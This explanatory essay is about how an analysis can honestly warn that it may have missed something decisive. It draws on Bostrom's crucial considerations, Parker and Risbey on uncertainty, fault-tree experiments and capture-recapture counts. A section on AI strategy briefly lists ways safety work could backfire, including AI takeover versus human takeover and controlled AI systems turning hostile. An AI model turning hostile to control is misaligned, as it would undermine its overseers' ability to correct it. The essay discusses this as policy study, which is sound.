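# How to say that an analysis may have missed something decisive

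## What an analysis can leave out, and what honesty about it requires

An analysis that ends in a recommendation is based on a limited list of factors. A factor missing from the list may be weighty enough to reverse the recommendation, and often the author cannot name it because the author, or everyone, has failed to think of it. An omission warning is a passage in which the author admits this. Economists, philosophers, risk analysts and climate scientists have worked on parts of the problem, and they do not fully agree on how much an author can honestly say in such a passage.

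In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at an Oxford conference, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) gives a simple example of what can go wrong. A walker in a forest has a map, a compass and a load of water. The walker fine-tunes the heading and works out how much water to pour away to travel lighter without running out. Then the walker looks more closely at the compass and finds that the magnet has come loose. The needle could now point in any direction, regardless of where north is.

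Before discovering the magnet, the walker had an imprecise estimate of the heading, which might have been a few degrees off and which more careful readings would have improved. After the discovery, the estimate has no basis. Taking more readings from the same compass does not help, and neither does widening the margin of error, because the margin would still centre on a direction for which there is no evidence. A walker who reports "north-east, give or take ten degrees" has disclosed the imprecision but not the magnet's effect on the compass.

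The reported heading was a conditional estimate, meaning that it holds if the analysis is sound and omits nothing decisive. Most published numbers are conditional estimates too. In *Never expect the expectation*, Smith (2018) takes the strict view that a probability that assumes a perfect model is irrelevant to decisions unless the forecaster also quantifies the effect of the model's imperfection.

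### Four terms for not knowing

A family about to buy an old house knows that the roof needs repair but not what the repair will cost. A builder tells them it will be somewhere between £8,000 and £15,000. The cost is a known unknown, a question that the analyst knows is open. The family also doesn't know whether the county will build a bypass behind the garden. One planner puts the chance at one in ten, another at one in two, and there is no record of similar cases to show which of them to believe. This is ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that no single agreed probability distribution can represent. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight made much the same distinction between risk, where people can determine definite numerical probabilities, and uncertainty, where they cannot. *Smith and Stern on uncertainty in science* (Curry, 2011), a post on a paper about climate policy, uses "ambiguity" for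 uncertainty in Knight's sense.

Suppose the ground under the house gives off radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in cellars, and nobody in the family has heard of it. Radon is then an unknown unknown, a factor the analyst has not thought of. *Awareness* (Schipper, 2014), a survey of formal models of the subject, describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. The family has no conception of radon, which is different from being unsure how likely it is. Another quotation for the roof would give them more information but leave them just as unaware of radon.

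Unawareness also differs from giving something a probability of zero. In the model in Holliday's (2024) *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, anyone who is aware of a possibility is equally aware of its opposite. So a buyer who is certain that the cellar contains no radon is aware of radon but wrong about it, while the family has no view either way. Holliday also describes an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable when it is losing money and hiding the loss by fraud. The investor is aware that profitability is in question. He may be overconfident about it partly because he has never conceived of that sort of fraud, and so does not notice that none of his checks ruled it out. Most unawareness in written analyses probably looks like this, with no gap that the reader can see, only an overly firm statement about something else.

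The phrase "unknown unknowns" became famous when the US Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld, used it at a news briefing in 2002, though engineers knew the distinction in the 1950s. Machine-learning researchers use it more narrowly, for an error that a model makes with high confidence. In *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) clarify Rumsfeld's usage and warn that known unknowns are less safe than they look. Suppose a gambler who has only ever met European roulette, with pockets for 1 to 36 and a single 0, sits down at an American wheel, which also has a 00. She knows that she does not know where the ball will land, and the chance she gives each pocket on her list, 1 in 37, is close to the true 1 in 38. But her list leaves out 00. The builder's range for the roof could fail in the same way if the rafters have a fault that he has never come across.

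### When a missing factor is crucial

Most omissions do little harm. Not knowing about the radon hardly matters if a fan in the cellar would clear it for a modest sum, because the family should buy the house anyway. Bostrom calls the omissions that matter crucial considerations. He informally defines one as a consideration that would overturn people's conclusions about where to direct their efforts if they took it into account. His slides also define the term more loosely, as an idea or argument that might plausibly reveal the need for a major change of direction or priority, not just a minor correction. Unlike the first definition, this one includes arguments that nobody has yet tested.

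Bostrom gives a more formal definition for utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce. Suppose the standard of evaluation is fixed and someone has settled on a high-level subgoal as the way to do well by it. A crucial consideration is then one that radically changes the expected value of pursuing that subgoal. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Bostrom also keeps the informal definition because an argument may cast doubt on utilitarianism itself, and a definition that holds the standard fixed doesn't cover that case.

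Bostrom uses the term "crucial consideration component" for an argument, idea or datum that does not change the conclusion by itself but has a substantial chance of playing a central part in something that does. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do good effectively, explains that the consideration it needs to be combined with may still be unknown. There is a good case for disclosing a component even when its significance is unclear, since a reader may know that other consideration.

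A deliberation ladder is a series of crucial considerations about one goal that point in alternating directions. Bostrom's main example is whether to vote in a national election. One should vote, to put the better candidate in office. But a single vote almost never decides an election, so the time is better spent elsewhere. But the result affects millions of lives, so even a one-in-several-million chance of deciding it is worth a trip to the polling station. But a vote can only matter in a close election, where about half the voters pick the wrong candidate. So either the candidates are nearly equal in merit or voters' judgement is almost no guide to which one is better, and in both cases one should stay at home.

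Each of these steps reverses the conclusion about whether voting does more good than harm. Bostrom's slides number ten steps, then an eleventh with only dots beside it. He told his audience that he had run out of steam and that there was no reason to think the steps ended there. He works through a similar series about funding nanotechnology, and closes with advice on how to act in such a position. The series is uncomfortable because each step, taken alone, reads like a finished argument. Someone who stopped at the third would have had a clear recommendation and no sense that anything was missing.

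### Left out, known elsewhere, or known to nobody

What an author can disclose about a missing factor depends on how it came to be missing. A surveyor who does not lift the floorboards knows it, so he can write down what he skipped, why, and which way his valuation would probably have moved if he had looked. An author has no good excuse for failing to disclose this kind of omission.

An analysis can also leave out possibilities that its author considered and dismissed. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, uses "black swans" for extreme events that are surprising relative to what people know, including events they had judged too improbable to occur. Faulkner and colleagues note that Europeans had the idea of a black swan from Roman times but thought it impossible until a Dutch expedition found some in Western Australia in the late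 seventeenth century. An author can guard against this kind of error by giving the reason for dismissing a possibility. For example, if a gambler lists 37 possible roulette results and writes "I leave out 00 because this is a European wheel", anyone who can see the wheel can correct her if she is wrong. From the list alone, they wouldn't know what she had assumed.

Other factors are missing because only other people know about them. Schipper's survey uses the example of a firm worth $100 a share. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off each share, and a potential buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would add $20. Neither has thought of the other's factor. To add probabilities to the example, suppose the innovation has a chance of one half and the lawsuit a chance of three quarters. The buyer then values a share at 100 + ½ × 20 = $110 and expects to gain $10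 by buying at $100. Including the lawsuit lowers the value to 110 − ¾ × 20 = $95, so she should expect to lose $5. Her arithmetic was correct, but the $110 estimate was conditional on the factors she had thought of, and the owner, the only person who could have told her so, had a reason not to.

The buyer cannot disclose the lawsuit because she doesn't know about it. But she can say whom she consulted, which records she never opened, and that the seller very likely knows things about the firm that she hasn't thought of. A reader can act on this, for example by calling the firm's former lawyer.

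An analysis can also leave out factors that nobody has thought of. The author can't tell these apart from factors known to other people, being unaware of both. Consulting others, such as asking a geologist about the house, can reveal only what someone already knows. So a list of the people and literatures consulted mainly helps readers judge whether the author has missed something known to others. The author can report only general features of the subject that make future discoveries more or less likely to bring surprises, and whether even this is possible is disputed.

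### Faithfulness and completeness

*False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment* (2015), by the philosopher Wendy Parker and the climate scientist James Risbey, sets two requirements for an honest report of uncertainty. The first, faithfulness, is that the report should match what its author believes about the extent of the uncertainty. An expert who thinks an outcome more likely than not is unfaithful if she reports it as unlikely, or if she reports only that it is possible and that nothing more can be concluded. Authors commonly break this requirement by writing that anything might be missing when they think their conclusion is probably right. They misreport their beliefs as much as an author who hides a doubt.

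Completeness requires a report to account for every significant source of uncertainty and all the relevant information available. Parker and Risbey describe a climate modeller who recognises that his temperature projection depends on his model's starting conditions, parameter values and structure, but who varies only the starting conditions and reports the resulting spread. His report is incomplete, and it is also unfaithful because he knows about the other two sources. If he had never thought of them, it would have been faithful but still incomplete. Candour is therefore enough for faithfulness, but completeness takes work to identify the sources of uncertainty.

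Neither requirement has to be met perfectly. They consider a report close enough if it leads the decision maker to substantially the same decision as a faithful and complete report would. This is close to Bostrom's test for a crucial consideration, though they arrive at it from climate science.

Parker and Risbey describe two pitfalls. One is to always use a single format, usually precise probabilities, whatever the state of the evidence. The UK Climate Projections of 2009 gave probabilities for quantities such as the percentage change in rainfall on London's wettest summer day in the 2080s. Parker and Risbey judged that nobody understood these quantities well enough to justify such precision. False precision can change a decision. Suppose an official will adopt a policy only if the probability of some event exceeds 0.65. She will adopt it if experts report 0.70, but she might not if they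 report what they actually believe, that the probability is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8.

The other pitfall is to ignore the risk of surprise. Parker and Risbey note that authors often acknowledge that surprises may happen, then use a method that in effect rules them out. One technique for combining climate models assigns zero probability to any range of change that none of the models predicts. Such a distribution would mislead a planner who wants protection against every outcome with a chance above 5 per cent. If she had known about the gap, she might have prepared for every outcome to which the distribution gives more than 1 per cent, because its tails are probably too thin.

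### Can anyone report a surprise in advance?

One objection is that authors have no information about unknown unknowns, so they have nothing to report. In 1981, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick imagined a critic raising a version of this objection to their own method of risk analysis. *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) retells the exchange. The critic says that any list of scenarios is finite and that the ones that worry him are those nobody thought of, so he is "never going to be satisfied". Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a category, "something else", for every possibility not on the list. This makes the list formally exhaustive, but they acknowledged that it leaves open what probability to give the new category.

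Parker and Risbey accept that nobody can specify an unknown unknown, but they deny that this prevents anyone from judging the risk that there is one. Logic supports them. In the standard models, an analyst can never know that she is unaware of a particular thing, because to know that she is unaware of radon, she would have to be thinking of radon. Schipper (2022), in *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness*, shows that this is consistent with her knowing that there might be something she is unaware of.

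Logical room for such knowledge is not yet evidence, and for evidence Parker and Risbey offer five risk factors. Other things equal, they argue, a genuine surprise is more likely when:

- the system is complex, with many interacting parts whose small changes can have large effects;
- the analyst knows little about it;
- the analyst overrates what she knows;
- the system has produced genuine surprises before;
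- conditions are now unlike those under which people studied it.

The climate has most of these. It has many interacting processes, some still poorly understood, and greenhouse gases are pushing it into new conditions. It has already produced one surprise, the Antarctic ozone hole, which came from an interaction of chemicals, clouds and sunlight that nobody had recognised. Parker and Risbey contrast this with a person who takes an aspirin for a familiar mild headache, where aspirin has usually helped and the risk of genuine surprise is negligible. The contrast matters for the reply because a reader would learn nothing from a warning that fitted the aspirin as well as the climate.

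Bostrom similarly expects few crucial considerations about how to live a good ordinary life, since billions of people have tried and have had plenty of feedback. He expects many about how to benefit the very long future, where most of what matters is unfamiliar. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) also starts from the observation that people apparently learn to identify when their awareness is likely to be limited.

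The reply refutes the claim that nothing can be reported, but it does not supply a number. Parker and Risbey think an author will rarely if ever be justified in giving a precise probability of surprise, so they settle for grades such as negligible, small and substantial. Smith demands a quantified allowance, a stricter standard that probably no one can meet for many subjects. The five factors also have weaknesses. Parker and Risbey concede that overconfidence is often hard to detect in oneself, and they support the list by argument and by the example of climate, without counting past surprises to see whether the factors would have predicted them.

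A further difficulty is how to report this judgement. Parker and Risbey's main remedy is to report less precisely, by giving a range of probabilities instead of a single one, or a wider range instead of a narrow one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did something of this kind in its Fifth Assessment Report, where the experts sometimes downgraded a finding from "very likely" (a probability above 0.9) to "likely" (above 0.66). Parker and Risbey complain that readers often could not tell whether the downgrade allowed for unknown unknowns or only for known unknowns that the models had explored too little. Widening the range also helps much less when an omission reverses the answer, as in the walker's case, than when it only makes the answer less precise. A walker whose compass may have a loose magnet needs to be told that the compass may be broken, how likely that is, and what to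 do differently if it is.

So a warning about omissions needs more than a wide interval, and the author can make it informative without naming the missing factor. The family's surveyor might write that he thinks it unlikely, though not very unlikely, that he has missed something decisive. If he has, he would expect it to be in the ground under the house, because the district has old mine workings and he is not a geologist. He could add that he visited for two hours, lifted no floorboards and spoke to none of the neighbours. He could also explain that a fault in the roof or drains would change only the price he recommends, but a problem in the ground could make the house a bad purchase at any price.

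## How often decisive arguments were missed in AI strategy

Parker and Risbey count past surprises among the signs that a subject will bring more of them. Nobody keeps a record of how often analyses have gone badly wrong in AI strategy, the study of which actions and trends would make the arrival of very capable AI go better or worse. But new arguments in the field have reversed earlier conclusions before, and this history is some evidence of how likely another omission is.

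### Seven answers about nanotechnology

Besides the example about voting, Bostrom's 2014 talk includes a deliberation ladder about whether to fund nanotechnology, which means making materials and machines at the scale of atoms. Several of the ladder's steps come from *Engines of Creation*, a 1980s book by the engineer Eric Drexler.

1. Fund it, because it could bring better medicine, better manufacturing and clean energy.
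2. Don't fund it, because armies and terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it, because someone will develop it sooner or later, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do it.
4. Don't add funding, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave them less time to prepare for the dangers.
5. Start a huge project at once, because nobody will prepare seriously until one is under way, and a project that starts earlier takes longer to finish.
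6. Oppose funding, because superintelligence or ubiquitous surveillance could remove the dangers of nanotechnology if either came first. Both have dangers of their own, but humanity will have to face those anyway and can choose only the order.
7. Don't oppose funding, because a small group has little influence on national budgets and would make enemies of the scientists whom it might otherwise persuade to add safeguards.

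The fifth step is the hardest to see. Suppose a project that starts today takes 20 years, while one that starts in ten years, with better tools, takes only 14. The early project finishes four years sooner, yet it gives the world 20 years of serious preparation instead of 14.

None of these steps shows a factual error in an earlier one. The third and sixth draw opposite conclusions from the same premise, that the technology will come whatever anyone does. From the third step on, much of the argument is about how rivals, governments and scientists will behave. Bostrom saw no clear reason to think that the seventh step was the last.

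The ladder is weak evidence of how often real conclusions get reversed, because Bostrom chose it to illustrate a predicament and doesn't claim that any funder followed the first step and then had to retreat. It also shows that a missing argument need not be new. Bostrom credits the fifth step, and part of the seventh, to Drexler's book, so an analyst who stopped at the fourth step in 2014 had overlooked an argument that had been in print for decades.

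### Bostrom's signs in 2014 and 2026

Bostrom suggested that people in this position first try to decide whether a few broad trends are good or bad, before working out how to influence them. He offered about a dozen guesses and called them very tentative. He wanted slower progress in computer hardware, because faster computers would bring AI sooner and let people build it with less understanding of what they were doing. He wanted AI itself to arrive a little later than it would by default, and he wanted the leading project to be years ahead of the next so that it could slow down at the end. He wanted faster research on controlling AI, and slower progress in nanotechnology and synthetic biology. He found it very difficult to tell whether economic growth was good or bad.

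If it is unclear whether growth does more good than harm, the same is true of much ordinary helpfulness. Bostrom imagines a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. The main effect may be to bring AI slightly closer, in which case she may have made the world worse in expectation.

Bostrom returned to the question of speed twelve years later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful launch would extend this to about 1,400. On those figures, launching at once raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

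Waiting may be better still, since safety work lowers the risk, though people go on dying in the meantime. Let p be the risk today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best delay in years is then

(1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or zero if this comes out negative. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the answer is about eight months. Bostrom then adds further factors one at a time. The table gives his results for that rate of safety progress, and each row keeps the factors in the rows above it.

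| Factors in the model | Best delay, starting risk 20% | Best delay, starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year of life adds less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

None of these factors is unusual, but each new one moves the answer in the opposite direction from the one before. In the 20 per cent column, an author who stopped at the third row would have recommended launching at once, and checking the arithmetic would not have revealed a mistake. In the 50 per cent column, the same factors change the length of the wait but never remove it, so whether a factor is crucial depends on where the analysis starts.

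In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom condenses his findings into the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to the point where general AI is possible, then be ready to pause briefly before they deploy it at scale. Both his answer and his standard of value have changed since 2014, when he preferred somewhat slower AI and was reasoning for utilitarians who care about billions of years of future lives. The paper sets that perspective aside, though a footnote recalls his 2003 argument that, from that perspective, very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk, the risk of losing humanity's long-term potential. The preface to the online version adds that the second analysis "might never get done". In a reply to a reader, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not argue that the paper's stance is the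 one he endorses all things considered.

The other signs have hardly changed. He still likes the idea of a leader who is far enough ahead to slow down, though he now observes that any lead is a matter of months. He cites models that support both sides on economic growth. He gives no new verdict on hardware.

### Five disputed reversals

People who feared advanced AI often wanted careful developers to build it first. To varying degrees, their warnings, contacts and money contributed to the founding of DeepMind in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, also gave OpenAI $30 million. The counter-argument is that more well-funded laboratories speed up the race and leave less time for safety work. It is unclear when this argument was first made, but it was familiar enough that the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden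 Karnofsky — History's most important century* listed among its topics whether Karnofsky regretted the grant.

Karnofsky gives the best reply in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an October 2025 interview. He argues that a careful company can develop precautions that others copy or that regulators later require. If the developers with most of the resources take even modest precautions, he expects them to hold off the reckless ones, much as the police usually contain criminals who obey fewer rules. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that the most reckless of the leading companies might determine the outcome, and that a terrorist can look for the model with the fewest safeguards. Karnofsky still supports the strategy. As Wiblin notes, he joined Anthropic in 2025, and he has a large financial stake in the company through his wife, who co-founded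 it. He therefore has an interest in this reply being right, although that doesn't make it wrong.

A similar dispute surrounds training from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, and many saw it as a step towards AI that does what people want. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, which it released in late 2022. Critics then argued that the method had attracted money and sped up deployment by making models pleasant and useful, but had not solved the deeper problems of control. Some think it makes those problems worse.

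Wei Dai, a long-time writer on AI risk, paraphrases a reply from Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers. Researchers may first have to learn to align present systems before they can align ones far more capable than people, so even someone who cares only about the harder problem has reason to work on the easier one. Dai would then ask whether other, less obvious problems deserve the effort more. The companies kept using the method. The dispute over whether it has done more good than harm may never end, because nobody can rerun the years since 2017 without it.

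Openness is the clearest case of a change in practice. OpenAI began by promising to share its research widely, believing this would spread the benefits and stop any one group from dominating. In 2017 Bostrom argued that openness about source code and science could make the race closer just as advanced AI arrives, so that a developer who pauses for safety loses. By 2023 OpenAI was withholding the size and design of its leading model, citing competition as well as safety. Because OpenAI profits from secrecy, its change in practice is weak evidence that the argument for secrecy is strong.

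In *Quotes*, a collection of recent passages on how AI safety work can backfire, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives a good reply. She grants that a few developers are easier to coordinate and regulate than many, but if they succeed, a very small number of people will hold an extremely powerful technology, which she thinks has historically gone badly. Wiblin adds that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from one in a thousand to one in two, a 500-fold range. Concentrating AI in a few hands may be worth the danger of tyranny if the chance is one in two, but it creates more risk than it removes if the chance is one in a thousand. Whether openness does more good than harm therefore depends on which estimate is closer to the truth.

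Pausing AI development to gain time for preparation could backfire. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, unused capacity accumulates, and AI could advance in a sudden and more dangerous jump when the pause ends. Bostrom lists this in 2026 as one of fourteen ways a pause could backfire, though the argument is older. Its strength depends heavily on the length of the pause. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, it would rise by about 19 per cent during a six-month pause and to 32 times its starting level during a ten-year pause. So the best reply is to pause late and briefly, or to slow hardware too, as Bostrom preferred in 2014. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its own lead on extra precautions, since such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

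Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne (2024) argue that safety measures can increase the eventual harm from AI. They compare AI development to a climb. If the climber will fall sooner or later, better equipment only means falling from higher up. Likewise, if some AI system will eventually fail, and safety measures let people build more powerful systems first, the measures make the failure worse.

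The conclusion depends heavily on the premise that failure is inevitable. Suppose an early failure would do 10 units of harm and a later one 100, and let s be the chance that the safety measures prevent failure. Expected harm with the measures is (1 − s) × 100, which is lower than 10 only if s is above 0.9. So if a later failure is ten times as bad, only someone very optimistic about safety research can reject the conclusion on these grounds. A better reply may be that some measures limit the damage of a failure instead of postponing it.

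### Wei Dai's argument about visible problems

Dai published a more general argument in November 2025, and *Quotes* reproduces its core. Dai calls an AI safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. While a legible problem appears unsolved, they are unlikely to deploy a dangerous system or let others deploy one. Other problems are obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot, and leaders may well go ahead while these remain open. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to delay deployment, which leaves less time for the problems that leaders cannot see. Dai concludes that, as far as existential risk is concerned, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value. Making a hidden problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because it gives leaders another reason to delay deployment.

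Suppose the visible problems need another 5 years of research and the hidden ones need 12. Leaders who see only the visible problems deploy in year 5, which is 7 years too early. If extra researchers solve the visible problems in 3 years, leaders deploy 9 years too early. If someone instead makes leaders understand the hidden problems, they wait until year 12.

Karnofsky had made a similar point to 80,000 Hours a month earlier, when he said that successful alignment research might give people a false sense of security. Dai's version applies even if nobody overrates the research, since the leaders can be right that the problems they know about are solved.

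One objection is that visibility comes in degrees. Working on a partly visible problem may be the best way to make people notice it, since demonstrating a fault often persuades people when a warning has failed. The same project can then remove one reason for caution and add another, and whether it helps overall depends on which effect is larger. This weakens Dai's conclusion for most actual research, which deals with problems that some leaders half understand, but not for problems that everyone already recognises.

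Leaders might also deploy a system despite dangers they can see. If competition would push a company to launch a system with a visible 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, unsolved problems were not delaying the launch, so solving them cannot bring it forward. This removes Dai's reason for thinking the work harmful, but also much of his reason for publicising hidden problems. His argument holds only if leaders are cautious about the dangers they understand and do not look for others. That describes some organisations well, but Dai gives no evidence of how many.

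There is also reason to be wary of the pattern, since one could argue against many clear improvements on the grounds that other people will respond badly to them. Dai answers that most people in the field already accept such an argument against making AI more capable, which is harmful largely because others may deploy the result too soon.

The argument's lateness matters as much here as whether it is right. It is only a few lines long and uses ideas the field already had, and Dai was dismayed that nobody seemed to have written it down in two or three decades. Others answered that many people had understood it implicitly, and that a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris contained its core. Even so, an analyst who relied on the published literature before November 2025 could easily have missed it.

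### Known downsides and "50+ε%"

By June 2026 the known ways in which AI safety work could do net harm were numerous enough for someone to draw up a list, with no claim that it was complete. It has eight entries:

- Regulation can go wrong in many ways, from provoking conflict between great powers to concentrating control.
- Activism can turn people against the cause.
- A takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI, and much safety work makes the first more likely relative to the second.
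- Attempts to control AI systems might make them hostile.
- The systems might have interests that matter morally, which would make control more costly and human extinction less of a total loss.
- Weak safety work can reassure people who ought to worry.
- As the field grows and becomes more professional, its integrity may decline.
- Safety work can speed up AI, through its results or through the people, money and attention it attracts. The founding of the three companies falls under this last entry.

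None of these is still an unknown unknown, and *Quotes* remarks that nearly all the recently discussed effects were known before. It also expresses doubt that anyone can weigh them against the benefits precisely enough to say, without an arbitrary judgement, whether a project is good in expectation. So an analysis may mention a downside and still give it the wrong weight, and a reader who looks only for missing items won't notice.

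In the same 2025 interview, Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether people working on AI could be reasonably confident of doing good, with odds of, say, 60 to 40, or whether the odds were closer to 51 to 49. Karnofsky said 60 to 40 was more reasonable for people with modest aims. But most people enter the field to influence the very long future, and he thought their odds were "worse than 51/49". He said the figure will get closer to "50+ε%", where ε is a very small amount, as they learn more of the relevant considerations. He added that he was excited to do the work and had to live with the possibility that his overall impact would be negative.

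*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), a post co-written by Luc Brinkman, opens by claiming that Karnofsky sees a 49 per cent chance that his actions are making things worse. The full passage, quoted in a footnote, doesn't support that number. A 49 per cent chance of harm corresponds to odds of 51 to 49, which Karnofsky had just called too favourable. He also gave no figure for harm alone. Wiblin's question had grouped "neutral or harmful" together as the unfavourable side, and Wiblin thought that most of the work would probably make no difference in the end. Karnofsky was describing where estimates tend to go as people learn more, and he was talking about people who hope to improve billions of years of history.

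His remark is one man's informed impression, and it concerns only the probability of doing good, whereas expected value also depends on the size of the gains and losses. Whether such odds should stop anyone from acting is a separate question, and Karnofsky himself carried on. Jesse Clifton may have decided differently. According to Brinkman's post, he stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 for similar reasons, but the post gives no details.

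### What the record can support

These cases are not a random sample. People who write about AI strategy remember reversals because they are striking, and they seldom have a reason to publish on a recommendation that still looks sound ten years later. Many of the reversals are also disputed. Of the five in AI, only the one about openness led a major developer to change its practice, and that developer had commercial reasons to do so.

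To find a rate, someone would have to list conclusions in advance and check them years later. Bostrom's dozen signs from 2014 would be a reasonable start, but in his 2026 paper he revisits only a few of them and judges by a different standard of value. Even a full review could undercount, because a conclusion that nobody has overturned may still be wrong. An author can therefore write that decisive arguments have surfaced late in this field more than once, but any figure for the share of conclusions they overturn, such as a third or half, would be made up.

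The record is more useful for showing where to look for a missed argument. The third and fifth steps of the nanotechnology ladder, the race among AI companies, what happened to training from human feedback, and Dai's argument all depend on how other people respond to a well-meant action. So an author who has worked out a policy's direct effects but assumed that competitors, investors and governments will carry on as before can say so, and can add that an error in this assumption is the most likely reason the conclusion would be reversed.

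## Estimating how much may be missing

Experiments suggest that people are bad at judging whether a list of factors is complete, even on subjects they know well. So when the rate of reversals is unknown, a warning based on how complete the list seems to its author may be unreliable.

### Why a car fails to start

The main evidence comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. The one in this study showed why a car might fail to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused.

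In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report that one group of 93 students, who saw the whole tree, put 7.8 per cent of failures under "all other problems" and 39.0 per cent under the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Another group saw a tree without those three branches. If they had fully allowed for the missing branches, they would have put 46.8 per cent under "all other problems", but they put only 14.0 per cent there. They spread most of the missing failures over the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for example, was 43.2 per cent, compared with 26.4 per cent in the first group.

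| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "All other problems" on the full tree | What it should have become | What people gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics were professionals with an average of about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a little harsh. On the same pruned tree, the mechanics made 41 per cent of the increase they should have made and the students made 16 per cent, although the groups of mechanics were small. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also less biased, but they still failed to adjust completely.

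These results are discouraging for anyone who writes omission warnings, because all the participants had been told in the instructions that the listed categories probably did not cover every possibility, and the form had a line for the rest. No group did the task without the warning, so we can't tell how much it helped, but it clearly did not help enough. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all, which suggests that an incomplete list of dangers can make the thing it describes look safer.

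These experiments compare people's answers with other people's answers, not with records of real breakdowns, so the students with the full tree may have been wrong too. Part of the effect may also come from a habit of giving every line on a form an equal share (14 per cent with seven lines, 25 per cent with four) and then adjusting too little. But the test was easy in that every mechanic already knew that ignitions fail and only had to remember it. Nobody can remember a factor they have never thought of, so there is little reason to expect intuition to do better with unknown unknowns.

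### Two lists and their overlap

If two teams work on the same question separately, an author can count the findings they share to estimate how much is missing, instead of relying on a feeling of completeness. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They net some fish, mark them, put them back and net again later. If the second catch includes half of the marked fish, it probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

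Suppose one team lists 12 considerations about a policy, another lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 12. If it also found half of all the considerations, its 10 are half of a total of 20. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about 4 are missing.

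With lists this short, a small change in the number of shared items changes the estimate a lot. It would be 24 items in total and 7 missing if the teams had shared 5, but about 17 in total and 2 missing if they had shared 7. One team might write "rivals will speed up" where the other writes "the leader's advantage will shrink", and whoever compares the lists has to decide whether these are the same consideration.

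A more serious problem is that the method requires the teams to be independent, so that an item on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. The more alike the teams' thinking is, the more their lists tend to overlap and the fewer items seem to be missing. If both teams trained in one department and read the same papers, they might share 9 items instead of 6. The estimated total is then 12 × 10 / 9, or about 13, and since they have found 13 between them, nothing seems to be missing. Two AI models with the same blind spots would be misleading in the same way.

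Even teams with nothing in common will tend to underestimate the total, because some considerations are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 30. Six are so obvious that every team lists them, and a team has a one-in-four chance of finding each of the other 24. An average team then lists 6 + 6 = 12. Two teams share the 6 obvious ones and, on average, 1.5 of the others, so the formula gives 12 × 12 / 7.5, or about 19. Together the teams have found 16 or 17, so they conclude that about 3 are missing, when the true number is 13 or 14. The result is therefore safer to read as a minimum, unless the teams divided the work between them, which shrinks the overlap and raises the estimate.

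The count also does not show whether any missing item is decisive. An author could roughly estimate the chance of this from the items already found. Suppose 2 of the 16 would each reverse the conclusion, and the 4 missing items are like the rest. The chance that at least one of the 4 is decisive is then 1 − (7/8)⁴, or 41 per cent. The chance that the conclusion is reversed is about 34 per cent if two decisive items cancel each other out, as successive steps of a deliberation ladder do.

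But the missing items may not be like the rest. People probably notice large, direct effects first, which suggests that what they miss is minor. However, several arguments that reversed conclusions in AI strategy were about how other people would respond to an action, and these were both important and easy to miss. So the 41 per cent only illustrates how to get from a count to a probability, and an author who used it would have to explain why the missing items should resemble the others.

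### How often error bars miss

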